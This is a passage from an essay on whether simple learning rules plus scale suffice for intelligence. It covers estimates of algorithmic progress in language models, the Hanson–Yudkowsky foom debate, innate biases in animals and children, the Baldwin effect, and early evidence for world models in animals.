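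Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The gap widened with scale, as one would expect if the transformer had raised *a*.

Gundlach and colleagues found nothing similar when they undid four later refinements to the transformer, such as newer ways of encoding the position of each word. The older version needed more computation, but by about the same factor at every scale, so these refinements seem to have changed A. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, saved less than a factor of 2 in computation over plain gradient descent, and that saving didn't grow with scale either. They did find it nearly impossible to make plain gradient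 descent work on larger transformers when each step averaged over more than 128 examples. But on these measurements, refining the learning rule mattered much less than replacing the architecture.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings from all the tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs, gives a factor of 21.7, but a network with all the changes at once saved a factor of only 7.9.

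Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested. So they extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a factor of 352.
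- A better division of computation between model size and data gave 3.7. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised engineers to increase the data more slowly than the number of parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, with a model called Chinchilla, showed that the two should grow together.
- Everything else gave about 2.6.

Together these make a factor of about 3,360. The first two items account for 88 per cent of it in logarithmic terms, which let the shares add up. Both bring larger gains at larger scale.

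The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating across five powers of ten. Widening or narrowing the gap between the exponents by a quarter altered the total, but the same two changes still made up most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which might do better with as much work. The comparison also can't show whether the transformer has greater reach, because Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the same E, 1.9, from both curves before fitting them.

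Other work supports the general finding. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale. So "only scale matters" is wrong even as a summary of the experiments on scale, because architecture partly determines how much a learner gains from each additional unit of computation.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

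Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to the same level of performance, but their estimates vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computation needed falls about 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* chooses 10-fold, mostly by judgement, and lists an estimate of 20-fold by Aaron Scher. Dwarkesh Patel and Han found only 1.57-fold in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, focusing mainly on the computation a finished model uses to answer.

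| Source | Yearly gain | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 | New training runs on small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Not given as a yearly range | Small experiments, extrapolated to larger budgets |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 | Four earlier estimates, pooled |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Test scores of published models |
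| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | One analyst's judgement of the literature |

Some of the disagreement is statistical. Ho and colleagues had no experiments in which only the algorithms changed, so they estimated how much of each model's improvement came from computation and attributed the rest to algorithms. They placed 179 models on one scale of ability. The best models gained about 0.30 points a year beyond what extra computation explained. In three families of Meta models trained at several sizes, multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. A year of better algorithms therefore raised ability as much as multiplying the computation by e^(0.30/0.168), or about 6.

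Small errors in that 0.168 greatly change the estimate because it is in an exponent. Calculating the yearly gain from each family separately gives 4, 5 or 20 times. Simpler methods can produce much larger errors. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training computation. Treating that as a monthly trend gives a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

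Scale explains another part, because Patel and Han spent at most 10¹⁹ operations on a model and so would have missed most of any gain that appears only in large ones. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, someone limited to 10¹⁶ operations might have gained only a factor of 20 from a decade of better algorithms, less than the factor of 32 from better hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough computation to use it.

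The measured rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on the baseline architecture. Consider a series of ever larger transformers that all share a design needing half the computation of an ordinary transformer. Compared with ordinary transformers, their advantage stays at a factor of two, so algorithmic progress is zero. Compared with LSTMs, the same models appear to improve by 63 per cent a year even though their design never changes, because LSTMs fall further behind as the computing budget grows.

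However, much of this "algorithmic" progress may come from better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Patel and Han tested this by combining each year's published model designs and training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs and methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

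Their result depends on the test, which was ten fairly easy sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. A collection called the Pile, rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because little of its content helped with the questions. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room for nearly everything. The factor of 3.7 does not include what they think was the main benefit of newer designs, which was to make very large training runs possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small models.

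Training data can also hide the computation used to produce it. In distillation, engineers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, trained this way, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training computation. The reduction looks like an algorithmic improvement only because the usual count leaves out the computation used to train the larger model.

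My reading of the table would be misleading if it stopped at the middle value, since the rows measure different things.

A gain of 1.57 for small models and one of 6 for the largest could both be correct. Very little of the measured gain came from changes to the learning rule, which bears on whether a simple rule is enough. Most came from one change of architecture, better training text, and the computation that made both effective.

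### The sceptics of scale

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks that a learner needs a lot of innate machinery, argued in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He pointed out that scaling laws are observations about the past and could stop holding, and that a model that predicts words better does not necessarily understand more. Both points are fair, because the formula for L does not guarantee that the exponent will stay the same or specify which abilities come with a given loss.

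AI progress has not stalled. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli cites METR's 2026 finding that this time had doubled about every 131 days since 2023 on software and research tasks. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress on their combined scale nearly doubled in the spring of 2024.

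But larger pretraining runs don't explain all of this. Every model that set a new record on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length and uses more computation when answering. Epoch AI observes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation. Marcus has so far been wrong about the wall, but the people who expected pretraining alone to keep producing similar gains were not quite right either.

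Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, partly because text leaves out so much of what people learn from the physical world. He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. METR's results don't settle whether he is right, because its tasks take place on a computer. The driving example shows how efficiently people learn, but a system that learned far more slowly could still end up driving as well.

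Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the race for scale as a co-founder of OpenAI, is a more surprising sceptic. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that research was becoming the bottleneck again. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. It is too early to judge that forecast, because a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years at fivefold growth a year. His claim that the recipe was changing has held up better. Patel and Han wrote in September 2026 that much of the progress of the previous two years had come from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of computation, and Sutskever conceded that the line between scaling and using resources better was blurring.

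Sutskever's deeper complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a less successful career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. Evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He therefore suspects that people have a better way of learning, though he did not say what it was. If he is right, gradient descent as engineers now use it is inadequate, but what is missing could be another simple principle.

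### A few insights or many modules

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive. Their exchange later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), in which "foom" means a sudden leap. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence depends on a fairly small number of deep insights, so a team that found the last of them might have a program that could improve its own design and overtake everybody else very quickly.

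Hanson thought that a mind is powerful because it contains a vast number of useful parts and pieces of knowledge, most of which help with only a few things. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he predicted that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from this content and from computation, with new architectures as "minor additions". If so, one team would be very unlikely to go from almost nothing to world domination within weeks because of an architectural discovery.

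Later developments partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, covers their disagreement about Cyc, a project to build intelligence from a huge database of facts connected by logic. Yudkowsky thought it unpromising, and Hanson was more favourable. The systems that succeeded learned from text that nobody had arranged into logical facts, which favours Yudkowsky. The transformer also favours him if that one architectural idea accounts for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

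The transformer's largest gains required scale, so it did not let a small team leap ahead. It improved efficiency by a factor of 8 to 29 in small experiments, and by a factor of hundreds only for people with enormous budgets and collections of text. Hanson seems to have underestimated architecture, but he was right that content and computation would be indispensable. A powerful insight that needs such scale produces slower and more expensive progress than Yudkowsky imagined.

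The dispute is now about what happens when AI systems do much of the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress could then keep accelerating with no additional computers or researchers. In older models of research, quantity could substitute for quality, so enough first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead gives two conditions for acceleration to continue. AI systems must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold up progress. They must also need less computing power to run, or a fixed stock of computers will be spread over more and more tasks.

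The second requirement leaves less margin. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient, and sustained acceleration needs slightly more than 2. Both requirements were met in 49 per cent of simulations that varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability. Acceleration never continued in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it continued in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

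So the pace of a possible leap depends heavily on a number that researchers can't agree on. The model also leaves out the computation needed to train new systems and test ideas. If the best ideas show their value only in very large training runs, as the transformer's history suggests, automated researchers with a fixed stock of computers would struggle to find them. Epoch AI considers a runaway acceleration less likely for this reason.

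## Built-in knowledge and biases

A transformer begins training with random weights, so its knowledge of the world has to come from its data. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought much the same of animals. Their general-process theory held that the laws of learning were the same for all species and tasks, so an experimenter could discover them in any standard set-up, such as a rat pressing a lever. In the 1960s, evidence against the theory came from a radiation laboratory and a company that trained performing animals.

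### Rats, raccoons and pigs

John Garcia was studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats and found almost none, except that the rats drank less. They drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber, but not from the glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the taste of the water mattered. When he flavoured the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats drank far less.

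Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats learn to avoid any signal equally well. Each time a rat licked a spout, it got saccharin-flavoured water and set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some rats ill and gave the others a shock to the feet. In later tests, the sick rats avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite. According to Garcia (1981), several journals rejected the paper, so he repeated the experiment with food pellets. Shocked rats avoided pellets of a certain size, and sick rats avoided pellets with a certain taste.

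The reversal is important because if rats simply noticed tastes more easily, the shocked rats would have avoided the taste too. But the original experiment had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Illness might make a rat wary of every taste for a while, and a shock might make it wary of every light and sound, without the rat learning any association. Van Miller and Domjan found that this does happen, though it wears off within hours. They then ran a stricter test in which each rat experienced its signal once and went through both illness and shock on different days, so that only the event directly following the signal differed. Days later, the rats almost entirely avoided a taste that had been followed by illness or a light that had been followed by a shock. They showed no sign of having learned to associate taste with shock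 or light with illness.

Adult rats might have learned from experience that food causes stomach trouble. To test this, Domjan and a colleague used one-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears were still closed, and replaced the light with the feel of cardboard. The pups showed the same pattern, so the bias is very probably innate.

Such a bias can save a rat a lot of learning. Adult rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins four to six hours later. Suppose a rat has encountered 256 things in that time, of which four were tastes. The rat has to consider only the four tastes as possible causes, whereas a learner with no bias would have to consider all 256 things. In terms of Levin's universal search, the bias saves six bits, a 64-fold reduction in the search. Needing fewer trials matters a great deal if each one poisons the rat. The drawback is that the rat is slow to learn unlikely pairings,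 although other experimenters, under very different conditions, have taught rats to avoid a taste by following it with a shock.

Keller and Marian Breland, animal trainers and former students of Skinner, had by their own count trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, using food as the reward. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. The pigs did this quickly at first, but over the following weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made this behavior worse. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box rubbed them together instead, much as raccoons rub the shell off a crayfish.

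The law of effect predicts the opposite, because rooting and rubbing delayed the food. The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift and concluded that nobody can understand or control an animal's behaviour without knowing its instincts and evolutionary history.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the drift looked more like Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal starts to treat a signal for food somewhat as it treats food itself. The coin signals food, so the pig roots at it. On this account, associative learning helps explain the drift, but the learning rule still doesn't explain why pigs root and raccoons rub. Unlike the rats, the pigs had already found the solution, and their built-in behaviour then made them worse at it.

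### Language without lessons

Skinner extended his account of learning to language in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), where he argued that people learn to speak because others reinforce what they say. Two years later the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the book in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*. He pointed out that children pick up much of their language by listening and imitating, without careful training by adults. An immigrant's child may learn a second language perfectly in the street while the parents, who try much harder, never do. People also understand sentences unlike any they have heard before, and Chomsky argued that calling this "generalization" does not explain it.

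All normal children acquire a complicated grammar quickly, which suggested to Chomsky that people are "somehow specially designed to do this". But he was more cautious about innateness than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the child's ability to process language might be largely innate, or might come from some sort of learning or from the maturing of the nervous system. He knew of no evidence for any specific claim about the relative importance of feedback and the child's own contribution.

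Pretraining in language models fits this part of the review. A model learns from sentences that people wrote, without being rewarded for speaking well. This is closer to Chomsky's account of a child who learns by listening than to Skinner's account of a child trained by reward.

The argument for innate grammar, known as the poverty of the stimulus, came later. English turns "The man is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front, giving "Is the man hungry?" From this, a child might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence, or the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only on sentences like "The man who is hungry is at the door", which the first rule turns into the ungrammatical "Is the man who hungry is at the door?" Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear the sentences that would show which rule is right, yet they choose the right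 one, so they must start with a preference for rules about sentence structure over rules about word order.

In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found that children aged three to five made various mistakes with such questions, but not the one the first rule predicts. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz replied in 2002 that the sentences that would show a child which rule is right are more common in ordinary text than linguists had assumed. Even if they are wrong, the argument shows only that children have some inductive bias, not that the bias is specific to language. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner must have some inductive bias.

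The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden suggested that children may learn language through a combination of mechanisms that evolved for more general purposes. Chomsky replies on chomsky.info that if she is right, that combination is the language acquisition device he had been talking about. By this definition, a transformer also has a language acquisition device, and the claim that people have one no longer conflicts with the idea of a general learner.

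### What Marcus would build in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes the general question as an equation,

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights. Marcus thinks the biological evidence against a blank slate is overwhelming. Newborn chicks can tell the movement of living things from other movement, for example, and a newborn brain has its basic structure even if its cells have never been able to signal to one another.

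The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose idea of "core knowledge" Marcus draws on, believes experiments with infants point to at least six innate systems. They deal with objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social relationships, approximate number, the geometry used in navigation, and the geometry of shapes. She doubts there are many more, because an infant with too many systems would need a lot of information just to work out which one to use.

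In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, Marcus proposed ten things that AI might need to have built in. Some resemble Spelke's systems, such as representations of objects, places and paths, and an understanding of causes. Others are more like features of a programming language, such as operations over variables and a distinction between a kind of thing and a particular example of it. Marcus later regretted leaving out time. When the moderator pressed him, LeCun said none of the ten needed to be innate.

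Marcus disputes DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, mastered Go "starting *tabula rasa*", which seemed to support LeCun. DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, a representation of the board, convolution, and a method of searching through possible moves and replies. They also gave it a procedure that exploits the symmetry of a Go board, but left this out of the later chess program because a chessboard lacks that symmetry. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had much less built in. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go without success, though he has no evidence of this.

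Marcus is right that learning did not start from a blank slate, but most of the built-in parts were not among the ten on his list, and engineers have since removed some of them. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the course of Go, chess and Atari games, so it could plan without the rules, although its search was still built in. Language models start with hardly any of the ten, apart from an architecture that is good at relating one piece of text to another, and they now write working programs and mathematical proofs. LeCun's answer has held up well for those tasks. Marcus called his positive case the weaker half of his argument because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many problems.

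Brenden Lake and colleagues took a position between the two in 2017. They wanted machines to have an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, and to build causal models out of reusable parts, but they did not insist that any of this be innate. They argued mainly from how quickly people learn. DeepMind's Atari program had practised each game for about 924 hours, against about two hours for the human player, and was still far worse at *Frostbite*. But in 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched typical human scores across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play at each, with no innate knowledge of physics or psychology.

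### One learner for the whole cortex

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers should build a "child machine" and educate it, rather than try to program an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He expected reward and punishment to be only part of the teaching, since a pupil who learned from nothing else would learn very slowly. He left open how much to build in, and mentioned that the machine could be given a complete system of logic.

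Some anatomical evidence supports Turing's hope. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has much the same layers and cell types everywhere, and in 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it carries out the same basic operation. The rewired ferrets, whose auditory cortex learned to process signals from the eyes, fit this idea. Jacob Cannell made the fullest case in a 2015 essay that describes the brain as a universal learning machine. He argues that people learn nearly all of their mental abilities and inherit only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits.

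Even a rough inherited architecture contributes a lot, because it determines which signals meet and where. A simple circuit that makes a baby look at faces also affects what its cortex learns from. Marcus argues that evidence of rewiring doesn't count against prewiring, because a brain can assemble a detailed first draft and then revise it. The ferret experiment shows that a region can take on another region's job when its input changes, but not that the region started out blank or that the ferret could have managed without the rest of its brain.

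Minsky cites the diversity of brain regions, and evolutionary psychologists have found a long list of behaviours, from music to swear words, in every culture. Neither finding settles whether a simple learning rule is enough for general intelligence. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen replies to Minsky that different regions may still follow from common principles, as the very different motions of planets and comets follow from gravity.

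### How much fits in a genome

The genome limits how much can be innate. Nielsen uses this limit to argue that the principles behind intelligence may be fairly compact. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions, each of which holds two bits. If half of that difference concerns the brain, about 125 million bits separate a human brain from a chimpanzee's, as much information as 25 million words of English. A crude description of every connection in a human brain would take about 70 quadrillion bits, half a billion times as much. So genes can't list the connections, and must instead specify a general plan and some principles that people might one day understand.

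In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a nearly opposite lesson from the same mismatch. He argued that most animals can do most of what they need soon after birth, so their abilities come mainly from evolution and only a little from learning. The plan for the brain must pass through the genome, which has limited capacity, so evolution has had to compress that plan into rules for wiring. He thought AI researchers should pay more attention to innate wiring and less to clever learning rules.

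A genome is large enough to list every connection in a worm's nervous system, but not every connection in a human brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and roughly 7,000 connections. Naming the two cells at the ends of each connection takes about 17 bits, so the list needs around 120,000 bits and would fit in the worm's genome more than a thousand times over. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. With 37 bits to name the target of each, the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, so it could list at most two connections in a million.

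But a short description can produce a lot of structure. A convolutional network can apply the same nine weights at every point in a million-pixel image, so nine numbers determine nine million connections. Genes could similarly specify an elaborate innate system for tracking objects, if its wiring is regular. And 125 million bits is small only compared with the full wiring diagram. At one bit per letter and 40 letters per line, it would make a program of about three million lines, compared with the thousand lines that Nielsen thinks are too few. Three million lines would have room for a simple learning rule, all of Spelke's systems, or hundreds more such systems.

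Genes cannot hold enough information to specify a brain completely. According to *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, a 1990 conference paper, experience supplies more information than genes can hold.

### Twenty switches

James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that what animals learn in one generation can become innate in later ones, even though parents don't pass on what they have learned. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built a very small model to show how this could happen.

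Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and a gene for each. The gene can fix the connection correctly, fix it incorrectly, or leave it for the organism to set during its life. The network is useful only if all 20 connections are right. There are 2²⁰ possible networks, so with evolution alone, each random guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Getting 19 connections right is no more useful than getting none right, so this is another case of Minsky's mesa problem, in which partial progress brings no improvement that could guide the search.

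An organism learns crudely, by setting its undecided switches at random up to 1,000 times and stopping if it finds the right network. Its chance of mating is proportional to a score of 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000), where g is the number of trials it needed. An organism born with everything right scores 20. One that never succeeds scores 1, as does any organism with a wrong gene. The table gives results calculated from this formula for organisms with no wrong genes.

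| Undecided switches | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | Almost certain | 19.4 |
| 2 | Almost certain | 19.9 |
| 0 | Nothing to learn | 20 |

With learning, each correct gene makes success more likely or quicker, so natural selection favours it before the set is complete. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) describes this as giving value to a subset of the genes that would otherwise be useless. Hinton and Nowlan compare it to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

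The simulation started with 1,000 organisms, in which half the genes were undecided and a quarter were wrong. Only about three organisms in a thousand had no wrong genes, and most of those had too many undecided genes to succeed. But mating kept producing new combinations, and once a few organisms succeeded, their descendants spread. According to *How to Shift Bias*, the average score after 50 generations was about 11.6, roughly the score of an organism with nine undecided genes and no wrong ones. Without learning, the average would have stayed at about 1.

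Learned settings become innate because an organism with fewer undecided switches finds the answer sooner and has more offspring. As the last rows of the table show, the process slows down because once only a couple of switches are left, learning is so quick that being born with the answer hardly helps. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, objected that the original run showed only that natural selection favours the ability to learn, since many switches remained undecided at the end. They ran the model until all the organisms were identical. The fully innate solution took over in about 17 per cent of runs, after some 2,000 generations on average. They estimated the chance of this happening without learning at about one in ten million. The solution would have become innate more often if organisms had been given about 250 trials instead of 1,000, because being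 born with the answer would have remained an advantage for longer.

The comparison overstates the benefit of learning, though, because the population without learning started with only a quarter of its genes correct. When Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, let half the genes start out correct, a population of the same size without learning also reached the target in about 17 per cent of runs. They also showed that the winning combination can spread despite mating, because each winner leaves slightly more than one winning descendant on average. Hinton and Nowlan had mistakenly claimed that mating would break up the combination faster than it could spread.

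Evolution could therefore find the target without learning, but learning made the search more efficient. Santos and colleagues estimate that about ten learning trials help the search as much as one additional organism. Hinton and Nowlan suggested that fewer trials would be enough, but learning is still more efficient because a trial takes far less time and energy than a life.

The effect works only if an organism can recognise the right network when it finds it, as Hinton and Nowlan note, and evolution must have supplied that ability first. In later work cited in *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of learning and the shape of the problem. It is also uncertain how often the effect occurs in nature, and Santos and colleagues knew of no clear case in a living species.

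### Language models on a child's diet

A child who hears a lot of speech has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Most leading AI companies no longer publish how much text they use, but Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child has heard.

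The ratio exaggerates the difference, because those models also learned law, medicine, programming and more than a hundred languages. A fairer test gives a model as many words as a child gets and examines it on grammar. Alex Warstadt and colleagues have run a yearly competition to do this, the BabyLM Challenge, since 2023. Entrants could use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. On the organisers' tests, the best entries in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words. They did so by going over the same text hundreds of times, which children don't do. In the second year, entries that used more computation generally did better. Ordering the text from easy to hard, as a parent might, mostly did not help.

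Networks may not need trillions of words to learn grammar in general, but the kind of generalisation that interested Chomsky still seems hard for them to learn from much less text. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on about ten million words of speech to children. When the networks had to turn unfamiliar sentences into questions, their behaviour fitted an incorrect rule based on word order better than it fitted the correct rule. This suggests that children have a useful bias that these networks lack. The networks also had only text to learn from, while children can see what people are talking about.

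A network can learn to match some words to pictures without being given a concept of objects or a rule for how words refer. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network to match what one child saw with what people were saying, using 61 hours of video from a camera the child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When the network had to pick the picture that went with a word from a set of four, it was right about 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. But the words were mostly common nouns, and the child had learned much more by 25 months.

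Chomsky and others have also claimed that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing about people from them. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on altered versions of English. One version shuffled the words, and another placed the marker for a verb's form exactly four words after the verb. The models learned every altered version less well than ordinary English. The four-word rule is a better test than shuffling, which destroys so much information that any learner would do worse. With the four-word rule, the difference from ordinary English was much smaller. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) studied several languages and found that models usually learned a real language better than its scrambled versions, but did not cleanly separate possible languages from impossible ones. Transformers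 seem to have a weak bias towards human-like languages, although nobody designed them to.

Genes can't supply the content of the text a child never reads, because the genome is too small to hold it. Using Nielsen's figures of one bit per letter and five letters per word, 27 trillion words contain about 135 trillion bits, while the whole human genome holds six billion bits. If genes explain the gap, they must help the child learn more from each sentence. LeCun argues instead that children get their information elsewhere. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, at least as much as a large model gets from text. However, children born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be the main reason that a hundred million words are enough for a child.

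### When a bias adds to reach

Copying numbers is a case where a built-in bias does more than reduce the number of training examples a network needs. Marcus used a puzzle like this in the 1990s to explain why he wanted operations over variables. The input is a number in binary, such as 0110 for six, and the right output is the same four digits. Each output unit has its own weights from all four inputs. Suppose the training examples are all even numbers, so the last digit is always 0. An input of 0 contributes nothing to the output, so gradient descent never changes the weights from the last digit, and the last output unit learns to give 0. Shown 0111, the network will answer 0110 or something close to it, no matter how many even numbers it was trained on.

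The network can instead be built to assume that one rule applies to every digit, by making all four positions share a single weight and bias. It then learns to copy from the first three digits, and copies the last one correctly without ever having seen a 1 there. The original network also had a correct setting, but could not find it from even numbers alone, however many it saw. When the training data contain only even numbers, the built-in assumption therefore lets the network learn something it otherwise could not. If the data include a few odd numbers, the assumption only reduces the number of examples needed.

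This may be why built-in knowledge has mattered less to engineers than Marcus expected. A collection of trillions of words includes most of the kinds of examples a model needs, and a company can often buy or generate the rest. An animal has only the experience it gets. Marcus gives the example of a newborn ibex on a cliff, which could perhaps learn everything about footholds by trial and error if it could survive its first mistake.

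## World models and planning

A world model is whatever a learner uses to predict what an action will lead to before taking it. A newborn ibex that could predict a fall, for example, would not have to learn about cliffs by falling. A model-based learner acquires a world model and uses it to compare actions. A model-free learner stores only how much reward each action has brought in each situation, and repeats the actions that brought the most.

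Suppose two commuters turn left at the same bridge every morning. The first does it because turning left has always got her to work on time, the second because he knows how the streets connect. Their behavior looks the same until the office moves. Then he can work out a new route at once, while she has to try streets until she finds a route that works. Campbell would have said that the second commuter is also trying streets, but in thought, where wrong turns don't delay his trip.

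### Evidence that animals look ahead

*The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of Cziko's *Without Miracles*, describes how Wolfgang Köhler gave chimpanzees on Tenerife problems such as a banana hung out of reach between 1913 and 1920. Almost all the chimpanzees could put a box under the banana and climb on it, and one could stack four boxes. All of them eventually used a stick to pull in food from outside the cage, and two joined a pair of rods to make a longer one. Unlike Thorndike's cats, the chimpanzees often paused and then carried out the whole solution without a break. Köhler called this insight, meaning that the animal had come to see the situation in a new way.

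Cziko objects that the word "insight" only renames the problem, because it doesn't explain how the animal arrives at the right new way of seeing. The apes' earlier learning also matters. In 1945 Herbert Birch found that young chimpanzees with little experience of sticks mostly failed to rake in food with them, but succeeded quickly after three days of playing with them. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons separately to push a box towards a spot and to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana was out of reach and the box was elsewhere, the pigeons looked back and forth, pushed the box under the banana and climbed up. A pause followed by a smooth solution is therefore weak evidence of a world model.

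In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, from the twelfth day the third group did as well as the group that had always found food. Tolman called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) notes that it casts doubt on the law of effect, since the rats had evidently learned much without food to strengthen their turns.

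The runs without food must have contributed something to the rats' learning. A defender of the law could say that a single rewarded run was enough, because one meal strengthened every recent turn at once, but then the rats that found food on the first day should have known the route by the second, and they improved only gradually. The runs without food may have given the rats a map, as Tolman thought, or may just have got them used to the maze, since even rats that never found food made somewhat fewer errors over time.

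Outcome devaluation is a cleaner test. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported training rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after the rats ate the pellets. Later they returned the lever but gave no pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing would bring. Rats pressed less if they had been made ill. Pressing had never led to anything bad, so a model-free learner would still have valued it highly. To press less, a rat has to combine two facts, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. This takes a world model, although a model of one step is enough.

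Adams also found that rats kept pressing after the devaluation if they had been rewarded for 500 presses instead of 100. Rats seem capable of both kinds of learning, and practice seems to turn a considered action into a habit.

### Planning without a model

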